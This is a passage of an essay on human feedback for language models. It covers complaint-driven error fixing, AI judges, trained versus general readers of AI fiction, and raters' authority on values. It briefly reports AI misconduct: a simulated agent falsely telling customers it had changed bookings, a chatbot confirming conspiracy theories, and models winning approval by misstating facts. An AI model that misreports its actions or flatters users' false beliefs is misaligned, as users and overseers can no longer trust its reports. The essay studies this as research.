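*compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French platform, acknowledges that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully. Correcting those votes for the effect of length doesn't reveal what the users would have thought after a careful reading. Agreeableness would be harder to correct for than length, because an answer that agrees with a user who is right should get credit for it.

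Replacing the voters with AI judges could increase the influence of formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers, one formatted with markdown (the codes that produce headings, lists and bold text) and the other in plain prose. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from an even split with so few verdicts. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did.

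### What a specific complaint adds

To find out how much specific reports help a model improve an answer, Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed answers with known faults. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, math and logic, and had another model plant an error in each. They made four versions of every answer, one for each type of error:

- **Swapped cause and effect.** Inflation forcing a central bank to raise interest rates became the rate rise causing the inflation.
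- **Missing detail.** A command to delete inactive accounts lost the word "inactive", so it would delete every account.
- **Wrong name or number.** An instruction named the wrong software library for the job.
- **Reversed logic.** A condition that should have been true became false.

The model that planted the errors also wrote three complaints about each one, in the style of a hurried user. One explained how to fix the error, another pointed to it without giving the fix, and the third said only that the answer was wrong. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without a complaint.

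| What the model received | Errors fixed, large model | Errors fixed, small model |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "This is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The middle two rows come from a smaller sample, but the order is the same for both models. A bare "this is wrong", which resembles a thumbs-down, improved each model only about a third as much as the full complaint did. The large model missed 13.7% of the errors when it worked alone and 4.4% with the full complaint, so the complaint let it fix about two thirds of the errors it would otherwise have missed.

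The researchers also used feedback from 1,000 real conversations. The large model resolved 70% of the issues without seeing the user's complaint and 89% with it. The small model resolved 26% without it and 53% with it.

The planted errors are a better test of a model's skill than of its knowledge about the user. The software library a program needs does not depend on who is asking, and the large model found most of these errors without help. A stronger model would presumably find more of them, so complaints about such errors would add less.

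The real conversations could have shown what only users know, but the researchers removed most of the relevant feedback. They wanted improvements that would help anyone who asked the same question, so they had a model filter out complaints that were subjective or specific to one user, such as the request for vegan pasta. The filter removed about 52% of the feedback. This was sensible for their purpose, but the fix rates therefore largely leave out the complaints that a more skilled model would still need.

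### When an AI judge prefers the faulty answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then tested whether an AI judge could detect the improvement. They selected the cases in which the model fixed the problem only when given the complaint, and showed both revised answers to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the real conversations, it preferred the answer that fixed the problem only 34% of the time when the large model had written the answers and 54% when the small model had. A developer relying on this judge might conclude that user feedback makes answers worse.

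The researchers give two explanations. First, revisions written without a complaint more often changed style than content, and the judge seemed to favor polished writing. Second, models are worse at judging corrections to errors they can't fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions of answers with planted errors, it picked the revision that fixed the error 87.7% of the time if Gemini had been able to fix that error unaided, and 72.2% of the time if it had needed the complaint.

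These results also rely on Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge which answers were really fixed, and for this task it had the complaint to check against. Its verdicts matched human checks well on the planted errors (kappa 0.81), but much less well on the real conversations (kappa 0.24, based on only 63 cases). Some real complaints, such as "that is incorrect", are also too vague to show whether a revision solved the problem.

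The low kappa weakens the 34% and 54% figures in particular. The researchers selected cases in which the same model had marked one revision as fixed and the other as not, so any marking mistakes would be concentrated in those cases. In some of them, the judge may have been right to prefer the supposedly faulty answer. The planted errors give firmer evidence. On those, the judge preferred the large model's fixed answers 54.6% of the time and the small model's 80.8% of the time. So it did miss real fixes, but probably less often than the 34% figure suggests. People did not check the judge's choices between answers because they found the long, technical comparisons too difficult.

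Liu and colleagues had earlier been more pessimistic about complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained small models on the results. Models trained on the rewrites that used complaints scored higher in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but lower in all four on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder.

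An AI judge graded both tests, so its errors might explain part of the disagreement, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. When Liu and colleagues compared the rewrites directly, a reward model given the complaint preferred the version that used it only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely, which would lower its score on WildBench's detailed requests.

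### Learning from a complaint

A complaint can show which words to change, unlike a thumbs-down. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only."

Their method calculates how likely the model was to write each token of its answer, then calculates this again with the complaint added to the prompt. The training signal for token i is

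A(i) = log [ P(token i, given the complaint) / P(token i, without it) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the conversation and the earlier tokens of the answer. If the model gave the word "water" a probability of 0.60 originally and 0.03 once it had the complaint, the signal would be log(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0, and training would make that word less likely. If the probability of "YES" rose from 0.80 to 0.88, the signal would be about +0.1, so training would leave that probability almost unchanged.

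The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations in this way. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a general chatbot test. Most other scores rose slightly or stayed the same, though one model got worse at difficult math and coding requests. The gains were small, but they came from messages users had already written and that nobody had to label.

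The method works only if the model understands the complaint, and a developer still has to decide how widely to apply it. A user who wanted one word this time may want an explanation next time, and another user who asks for pasta may want bacon in it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that one message can call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. A developer can use a complaint about a broken program to improve the model for everyone, but a dietary requirement belongs in that user's settings.

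Some user feedback shouldn't lead to any change, even when it is accurate. Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for answering harmful requests that it should have refused. These users were correctly reporting that they had got what they wanted.

### What users cannot see

A user can report only what they know. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A classifier flagged conversations in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs or take over their personal decisions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or writing the messages that ended a relationship. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

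The share was above average even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had followed Claude's advice against their own values, often because they had come to regret it. Users who regretted a message knew something had gone wrong, while those who believed the conspiracy theory did not. Users choose which conversations to rate, so these shares may not hold for all conversations.

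Politeness can also hide failures. OpenAI treats a thumbs-down as a fairly reliable sign of trouble, but many people thank an assistant that has failed and look elsewhere. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this with small models that worked by day and trained each night on the tasks that a separate model judged successful from users' reactions. In a shopping test, the simulated users knew whether they had got the right product. One version of the judging model mistook polite resignation for success, and three of its five runs collapsed as the shopping model learned from its own failures. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs did nearly as well as training on the true outcomes, but they declined later.

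A better reader of reactions didn't help in a customer service test, because the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's database. An agent could tell a customer that it had changed a booking when it hadn't, and the customer would thank it. The reader interpreted the thanks correctly, but the agent had failed 80% of the tasks that the reader chose for training. The customers could have given an informative report only after finding out whether the change had gone through.

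## Whose taste is informative about writing?

Someone who reads a story sees all of it and can say whether they enjoyed it, unlike the simulated customers, who could not see the company's database. But developers usually ask raters which of two stories is better, and "better" can mean that the rater enjoyed one more, that most readers would, or that one is better by the standards of people who have studied writing.

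### Enjoyment, popularity and craft

Much of what people use models for is meant to be enjoyed by one reader, and only that reader can report whether they enjoyed it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that more than a third of the conversations it studied involved generating fiction, including fan fiction, role-play and erotica. The people who asked for this fiction wanted something to enjoy, even if a novelist might find it trite.

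Popularity depends on what other people like, so a rater's prediction of it can be wrong. A model trained on millions of readers' choices may predict it better than an editor can. The most direct evidence of popularity comes from asking a representative sample of the public.

People with training are the natural raters of craft, provided that they share a standard. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues designed a questionnaire for rating very short stories on literary originality, effect on the reader and, to some extent, commercial potential. When literary scholars used it on anonymous stories by human writers, more experienced writers tended to get higher ratings, although the sample was small.

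The same researchers criticize a 2024 study in which general readers preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets. About 90% of its participants seldom read poetry, and two thirds did not know the poets whose work they read. The criticism is fair if someone uses the result to judge literary merit, but people who seldom read poetry are the right sample for learning what such people like.

### Two groups of readers, the same texts

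In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had trained and general readers judge the same pairs of texts. The trained readers were 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programs such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. The 516 general readers had college degrees but no special training in writing.

The 28 writers also wrote the human texts, which were excerpts of up to 450 words imitating 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Three writers imitated each author. For every excerpt, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions.

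Readers compared one human excerpt with one AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw a passage by the original author and chose the excerpt that imitated it more closely. They explained every choice in writing, and no writer judged their own work.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a narrower set of texts. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works except the passage the model would have to imitate. The median cost was $81 per author.

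| Readers and AI text | Odds ratio for quality | AI chosen as better written | Kappa for quality | AI chosen as closer imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, prompted AI | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 29% |
| General readers, prompted AI | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 51% |
| Trained readers, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 74% |
| General readers, fine-tuned AI | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 | 80% |

The paper reports the results mainly as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI excerpt 70% of the time, its odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, while the human excerpt's odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 5.4. In general, if p is the share of choices that go to the AI,

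odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)] / [(1 − p)/p] = [p/(1 − p)]²

A ratio of 1 means an even split, and a ratio below 1 favors the human writers. Squaring makes these ratios look more extreme than the readers' actual choices. The paper describes the trained readers' 0.13 as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing, but those readers chose the human excerpt only 2.7 times as often as the AI one.

Readers clearly judged the quality of the writing differently from how closely it imitated an author. Across both groups, they chose the fine-tuned model's imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro as the closer one 94% of the time, but as the better written one only 49%. For Tony Tulathimutte, a novelist with an unusual comic voice, the figures were 18% and 56%.

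The fine-tuned models also had advantages over the writers. They had trained on everything an author had published, whereas the writers had 20 passages, and GPT-4o corrected the grammar and awkward phrasing in the models' excerpts before anyone judged them. The models therefore might not win on equal terms, but the result still shows how trained readers judge AI writing that they slightly prefer to their peers' writing.

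### A clear average from readers who disagree

A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers chose the same excerpt about 55% of the time, against 51% expected by chance. Two trained readers agreed on about 77% of the prompted pairs, against 60% expected by chance. Even so, the general readers almost certainly preferred the prompted AI text overall.

Suppose that every general reader ignored the excerpts and picked "AI" at random, with a probability of 57%. Two readers would agree no more often than chance, so kappa would be 0. But 19 general readers judged each of the 150 prompted pairs, and over those 2,850 choices the overall share for "AI" would still nearly always be within two points of 57%.

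The real readers responded to the excerpts a little, and averaging their choices makes this easier to detect. If we treat kappa like the psychiatrists' ICC, the formula for averaging raters gives a panel of 19 general readers a reliability of 0.62, close to the 0.68 of three trained readers. A large enough panel can therefore measure general readers' taste quite well, even though one reader's choice tells us very little about it.

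General readers' preferences were a poor guide to those of trained readers. General readers chose GPT-4o's prompted excerpts over the human ones 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%. Trained readers chose Claude's 43% of the time and the other two models' only 19%. A developer who asked general readers which model to use might well have picked GPT-4o, which tied for last among trained readers. Hiring more general readers would have made the developer more confident in that choice without correcting it.

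Having many readers also doesn't make up for having few texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 people compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. With so many readers, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post by someone who took the quiz, mentions only five choices. The AI had also picked the human passages before writing its own versions. The blogger thought some of the human passages were not especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognize one. The quiz is strong evidence about those passages but much weaker evidence about AI writing in general.

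### What each group looks for

The readers' explanations help show why the groups differed. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared the trained readers' explanations with those of a smaller panel of 131 general readers. General readers often said an excerpt "flows well" or is easier to follow. Trained readers wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, versus 79) and more often discussed the narrator's voice, a character's inner life or a particular image.

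One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author known for very long sentences. It is hard to dispute that the reader disliked them, but the complaint might be evidence that the imitation was good.

The instructions may have increased the difference between the groups. Readers had been told to consider coherence, fluency (natural and smooth writing) and effectiveness, so general readers who praised an excerpt's flow may have been following instructions. Readers weren't asked which excerpt they had enjoyed more or would rather continue reading, so the general readers' votes are only indirect evidence of enjoyment.

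Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for similar differences in five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 raters. They measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each rater, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories that person would prefer, and checked which features contributed most to the predictions.

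The program sorted the raters into two groups without information about who was an expert. Most general readers gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while most critics and professional writers gave more weight to the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. Literature students were divided between the groups.

Preference for AI writing ranged from 57.6% of comparisons in a dataset rated by business students to 2.2% in one rated by literary experts. Much of that difference may come from the human writing used, since the students compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers, while the experts compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*. The two reader profiles have a similar weakness, because raters in different datasets read different stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is better evidence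 that raters' training itself is associated with different taste, because both groups judged the same texts.

Marco and colleagues also cite research in which RLHF reduced a measure of linguistic originality by about 30%. This might be because raters reward prose that is easy to read, although training for safety or coherence could also cause it. A developer who wants original writing might therefore need trained raters even if most users would not miss the originality.

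### Did trained readers recognize the AI?

Two explanations could account for the trained readers' change in preference after fine-tuning. They may have judged the quality of the writing both times, and the fine-tuned models wrote better. Or they may have recognized habits typical of AI prose in the prompted excerpts and marked the excerpts down for them, so the preference for human writing disappeared when fine-tuning removed those habits. If the second explanation is right, trained readers' ratings would lose their value once models no longer had those habits.

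AI detection results seem at first to support the second explanation. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were much less likely to choose prompted excerpts with high detection scores, and fine-tuning removed this effect.

However, Pangram was so accurate that its score was almost the same as a label for AI authorship. In the paper's statistical models, the effect of the detection score on trained readers' judgments of quality is −2.01, and the effect of AI authorship is −2.02. Anything the readers disliked about the AI excerpts, including bad writing, would have produced the same penalty. Pangram flagged only one of the 30 excerpts written by fine-tuned models, which leaves little evidence about how readers would treat detectable excerpts from those models.

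The trained readers' judgments of quality and imitation are somewhat better evidence for the second explanation. The correlation between the two judgments was 0.64 for prompted excerpts and fell to 0.39 after fine-tuning. For general readers, it fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that signs of AI had lowered the trained readers' opinion of both the quality and the imitation. But an excerpt full of awkward metaphors could also deserve to lose on both.

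Clichés are one such sign, but they accounted for only about 16% of the trained readers' penalty for detectable text. They are also a fault in human writing, so a reader who objects to a cliché is judging the writing, even if the cliché also reveals the author.

The strongest evidence for a real improvement is that trained readers agreed more after fine-tuning. Their kappa for quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67, so two of them chose the same excerpt about 84% of the time. If they had depended on AI habits, their agreement should have fallen when those habits disappeared. A simple rule such as "choose the human" can't explain the agreement either, because they favored the AI excerpts by only 58% to 42%. They seem to have shared a standard that still worked when they could no longer easily recognize the AI.

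The study's design may partly explain the increase. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, which the researchers paired with three human ones. A single very good or very bad AI excerpt could therefore produce agreement on three pairs. Readers from similar writing programs might also share a superficial preference, such as one for lively narrators.

Their explanations suggest more than that. In one example, the three trained readers compared the same human imitation of Tulathimutte with an excerpt from prompted GPT-4o and then with one from fine-tuned GPT-4o. All three preferred the human excerpt to the prompted one, and two objected to the prompted version's simile comparing some dull weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three preferred the fine-tuned excerpt to the human one, two of them because of its narrative voice. The human excerpt was praised for its restraint in the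 first comparison, but in the second, one reader called it "very distant and expository".

In later interviews, 21 of the writers learned that they had preferred AI writing. One recalled "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. If many writers chose this way, their quick choices may not have reflected the standard they would defend after more thought. But the writers now had a professional reason to explain away their choices, and the researchers had selected only pairs in which the AI excerpt won.

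The evidence favors a real improvement, though trained readers may also have used AI habits as a shortcut for judging the excerpts. Researchers could test this directly by removing those habits from prompted excerpts without otherwise improving them, and adding harmless ones to human excerpts. If trained readers then changed their verdicts, the habits would be responsible.

After fine-tuning, both general and trained readers favored the AI, but general readers favored it more. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had found no significant difference with 131 general readers, but the difference was significant with the larger panel of 516. That panel chose the fine-tuned AI 70% of the time, compared with 58% for trained readers, so a developer relying on it would have overestimated the models' lead with trained readers.

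### Longer stories and newer models

A reader can judge a narrator's voice from 450 words, but not whether a plot holds together or an ending works. According to *Fabula* (2026), writers' complaints about AI fiction include predictable, moralizing endings and a lack of subtext. Readers have little chance to notice such faults in an excerpt. *Fabula* adds that newer models appear to be getting better at creative writing.

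Some faults in long stories have little to do with taste. Any attentive reader can notice when a character dies in one chapter and reappears in the next without explanation. *Lost in Stories* (2026) measured consistency errors in stories by many models. GPT-5 scored 0.113 (lower is better) on stories averaging about 9,050 words, while GPT-4o, the model that Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned, scored 0.711 on stories of about 1,240 words. Results from 2024 models may therefore be poor evidence of how readers would judge a long story by a newer model.

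Several tests of newer models have used AI judges in place of readers. In *POLARIS* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded a range of writing tasks and gave GPT-5.4 an average of 9.46 out of 10 and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 9.32. Scores this close to the maximum make it hard to tell good writing from excellent writing, and they don't show which model's stories people would enjoy more.

*From Personas to Plot* (2026) used two AI judges to find faults in stories of 20 and 100 pages. The researchers checked a sample of these criticisms against the text and agreed with 85% of one judge's and 82.5% of the other's. This is good evidence that most of the criticisms were reasonable. But the researchers checked only criticisms the judges had made, so they could not tell how many faults both judges had missed, or whether a reader would have wanted to finish the story.

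Cost is one reason to use AI judges for long stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained readers $75 for ten judgments of quality, each involving up to 900 words. At the same rate per word, comparing two 100-page stories with 250 words a page would cost more than $400.

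## Are judgments about values exempt from the skill gap?

A developer can give trained readers and general readers the different kinds of prose they like. But some decisions about a chatbot need to be the same for everyone, because they also affect people who never use it. Examples include whether it should write campaign messages aimed at undecided voters, and whether it should tell someone who uses an illegal drug how to avoid an overdose.

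On questions of value, people may deserve a say because the outcome affects them, whatever they know about the subject. When a town votes on whether to allow a casino, a resident who knows nothing about gambling has one vote, and so does a resident economist who has studied it for decades. Living in the town gives both standing, meaning a right to take part in the decision. A model that knew more about casinos than the economist would still have no vote. If ratings about values work like votes, they still count however wide the skill gap becomes.

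This argument holds even if moral questions have right answers. A patient may refuse an operation when the surgeon is right that it would help, and the public may be entitled to decide a moral question even if it gets the answer wrong. But if there are right answers, ratings are also evidence about them, and a model might become a better judge of them than any rater, though people would still have the right to decide.

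If developers deferred to experts on moral questions, someone would still have to choose which experts to follow. MedEthEx, an early attempt to automate medical ethics, learned from one ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, point out that it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Medical ethicists do disagree, about both particular cases and general principles.

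### Three jobs for a rater

Most raters have never had anything like a vote. Coyne distinguishes three roles a developer can give raters. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can overrule them freely. In the evidence model, a rating gives the designers a reason to believe something about the facts (this dose is dangerous) or about a community's views (most people here find this word offensive). In the authority model, the raters' choice gives the designers a reason to act, whether or not it is correct.

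The raters' job affects how a developer should choose, instruct and check them, and how to combine their verdicts.

| Job | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own verdicts, or with other raters | A single verdict is usually enough |
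| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement or the designers' verdicts | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement or the designers' verdicts | Whatever is fair, often majority rule |

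Coyne thinks a lone rater has no authority. A group can gain authority if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees, at least implicitly, to let the group decide. The group then works like a small legislature. Majority rule is a natural starting point, especially if the group votes on many issues, because people who lose one vote may win another.

Raters do different jobs for different questions. They can provide evidence about facts, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about a community, such as whether it finds repeating the swear words in a popular song offensive. Coyne would let the company decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, since the chatbot is its product. Coyne's example for authority is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who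 won, but the public has a claim to be heard on whether a widely used system should refuse to discuss it.

Only the authority model fully supports the claim that judgments about values are exempt from the skill gap. A capable model may apply a company's policy more consistently than a hired rater, so raters who extend the designers' judgment are as replaceable as raters who check facts. A model may also predict what a community finds offensive better than one member can, but the developer has to keep asking the community to check whether the predictions are still right.

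### Mixing the jobs

A developer can't combine extension with authority, because authority requires raters to be independent. Designers remove that independence when they select raters for agreeing with them, train them on worked examples and overrule them when they deviate. Similarly, a parliament would have little authority if the government could dismiss every member who voted against it.

Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because the designers' opinion and the truth are different standards. They don't conflict if the designers want raters to track the truth, in which case the designers should choose raters who are good at that, even if those raters often disagree with them. Authority and evidence can go together. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because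 jurors are chosen at random.

Coyne's main examples are two RLHF projects from 2022. One is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI's researchers said they were training on their own preferences. They wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This fits the extension model. But the researchers also asked applicants how well they could recognize speech that different groups would find sensitive, which is a qualification for giving evidence. And they told raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters so often disagree.

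Anthropic's researchers took nearly the opposite approach. They let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, did not filter them for agreement, and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". This fits the evidence model. But they discussed hard cases with the raters in an ongoing chat channel, which mixed the researchers' judgment into the evidence.

Coyne considers these minor lapses, and the one at OpenAI may not be a lapse. Researchers who know they might overlook an insult to a group they don't belong to have good reason to want raters who would notice it, and Coyne allows this exception. Coyne worries more about a company that claims to defer to its raters while keeping control of their verdicts, because it could appear to share responsibility for harm when it alone is responsible.

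Neither project gave its raters authority or set out mainly to collect views about values. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) labeled 6,501 items from Anthropic's data by the main value involved. Seeking information accounted for 37%, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, and justice and rights for 3%. The sample included answers that raters rejected as well as those they chose, so these figures measure what the conversations were about rather than what the raters valued. A developer who wanted to know what people think about justice would still find little evidence in this data.

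### Whether there is a view to report

A representative sample of people with every right to decide may still have no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when researchers asked the same people about the same political issues at different times, the answers had little to do with one another. Ghafouri and colleagues, who see the same problem in RLHF, sort raters' responses into four kinds:

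- **Non-attitudes.** The person has no view and answers because the task requires it. These responses contain no information about values.
- **Constructed preferences.** The person forms a view on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. These contain some information, but a different wording might have produced a different answer.
- **Measurement artifacts.** The person misread the task or made a slip.
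- **Genuine preferences.** The person has a view that survives rewording, stays fairly stable over time and fits with their other views.

A developer can tell these apart by showing raters the same item weeks later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or asking several questions about the same value. A rater with a genuine preference should answer fairly consistently.

Existing datasets contain a few accidental tests of this kind. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, the same person's scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, three requests each appear in two different wordings. Raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring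 alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given conflicting scores to the same exchange. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These counts cover only conflicting ratings, so they don't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. All the conflicts over generic content such as greetings were non-attitudes, while conflicts over values were mostly constructed preferences. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another. That rater did respond to something in the answer. The researchers accept that if someone prefers one answer in 75% of contexts, a developer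 can reasonably treat this as a weak preference.

In PluriHarms, the errors of inconsistent raters did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters therefore raised the scores and flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not have screened these people out in advance.

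It isn't clear that the filtered verdicts are better. Part of the pattern may come from the scale itself, because someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Whether filtering is an improvement also depends on the raters' role. If their ratings are evidence about harm, a developer can drop inconsistent raters, provided that consistent ones really are more accurate. If the raters have authority over the decision, dropping the inconsistent ones excludes people who happen to be more lenient, whereas elections don't exclude people who might have voted differently a week earlier.

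If a change of wording can move a rater from 0 to 100, whoever writes the question has some of the power the raters were supposed to have, even when every vote is counted.

### Facts inside a value judgment

A settled opinion about what a chatbot should do usually depends on beliefs about what would happen if it did. One example is whether a chatbot should tell people who already use an illegal drug how to avoid an overdose. Suppose this advice prevents some overdoses but also makes the drug seem safer, so a few other people start using it. Two raters, Ana and Ben, want to avoid both harms, but Ana thinks one overdose is as bad as ten people starting the drug, and Ben thinks it is as bad as two.

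| Expected results per 100,000 conversations | Ana (one overdose = 10 new users) | Ben (one overdose = 2 new users) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 overdose prevented, 20 new users | 10 against 20, so refuse | 2 against 20, so refuse |
| 4 overdoses prevented, 15 new users | 40 against 15, so allow | 8 against 15, so refuse |

If both raters believe the figures in the top row, they agree that the model should refuse, and a developer who saw only their verdicts would not know that their values differ. If they then learn that the bottom row is right, Ana changes her verdict but not her values, and her disagreement with Ben becomes visible.

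A model that knew the subject better than Ana could correct her in this way. But if the top row was right, a model could get her approval by giving her the figures in the bottom row. Ana can't check either set of figures, so her verdict depends on the model's honesty about the facts, and her standing doesn't protect her from being misled. But no study of overdoses could show that her ratio of ten to one is mistaken.

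A developer could therefore ask people how they weigh the harms and take the figures from the best available research. But few people have a ratio like Ana's ready, and one they invent when asked may be another constructed preference. It may be easier to show them both rows of the table and ask what the model should do in each case. If a rater's verdict is the same in both, the developer can count it without first settling the facts.

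AI advice can also change how people weigh harms. In an experiment reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. It influenced participants' judgments even when it gave no reasons. Such advice can't have corrected a factual mistake, since participants had already been told how many people would die.

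In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), one participant had considered an action "categorically wrong" until a reasoning model called the situation ambiguous. But participants who interacted with a different model did not treat it as a moral authority, and one described it as "simply a soulless machine" that calculates how many people to save.

### Rating a chatbot against an ethicist

The case for letting models correct people's values as well as their facts would be stronger if models reasoned better about morality than experts do. Several studies have asked people to compare the two. In an early one, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of undergraduates. But undergraduates aren't experts, and a reply, *Stylistic Language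 Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the result to how the answers were written.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4 with a stronger adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. GPT-4 answered 20 dilemmas from the column after seeing one of Appiah's replies as a model of style. Without knowing who had written which, members of the public found GPT-4's advice more useful in 59.6% of comparisons, MBA students in 51.3%, and a panel of academics and clergy in 55.5%. Only the public's preference was clearly different from an even split. Just 11 panel members made these comparisons, so their result is compatible with a sizable preference in either direction.

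In a larger study with 642 members of the public, people chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time when they didn't know the source and 46.8% when they did. The advice was identical, so the label alone caused the difference of about seven points. When the researchers showed only the dilemma and asked whose advice people would rather have, people chose the AI 27.4% of the time. That question was about the source rather than the usefulness of a text, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

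In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), people also agreed less with moral judgments they believed an AI had written, whoever had actually written them. But they had to guess the source, so some may have disliked an answer first and then concluded that it came from an AI. In dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with people's. The models were from the GPT-3.5 family and are now very old.

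Ratings like these show whether readers find advice useful or acceptable, which matters to a company that wants people to read it, but they can't show whether the advice is right. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the content and the writing together, so GPT-4 may have won some comparisons because its writing was easier to read.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest warning that judgments about values may not be exempt. About 590 members of the public compared how six language models and people without training in philosophy answered moral problems. They compared the answers on five skills rather than overall, including spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, and noticing what further information would help. On 12 cases from published research, no model did significantly worse than the human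 respondents on any skill, and GPT-4o did better on four.

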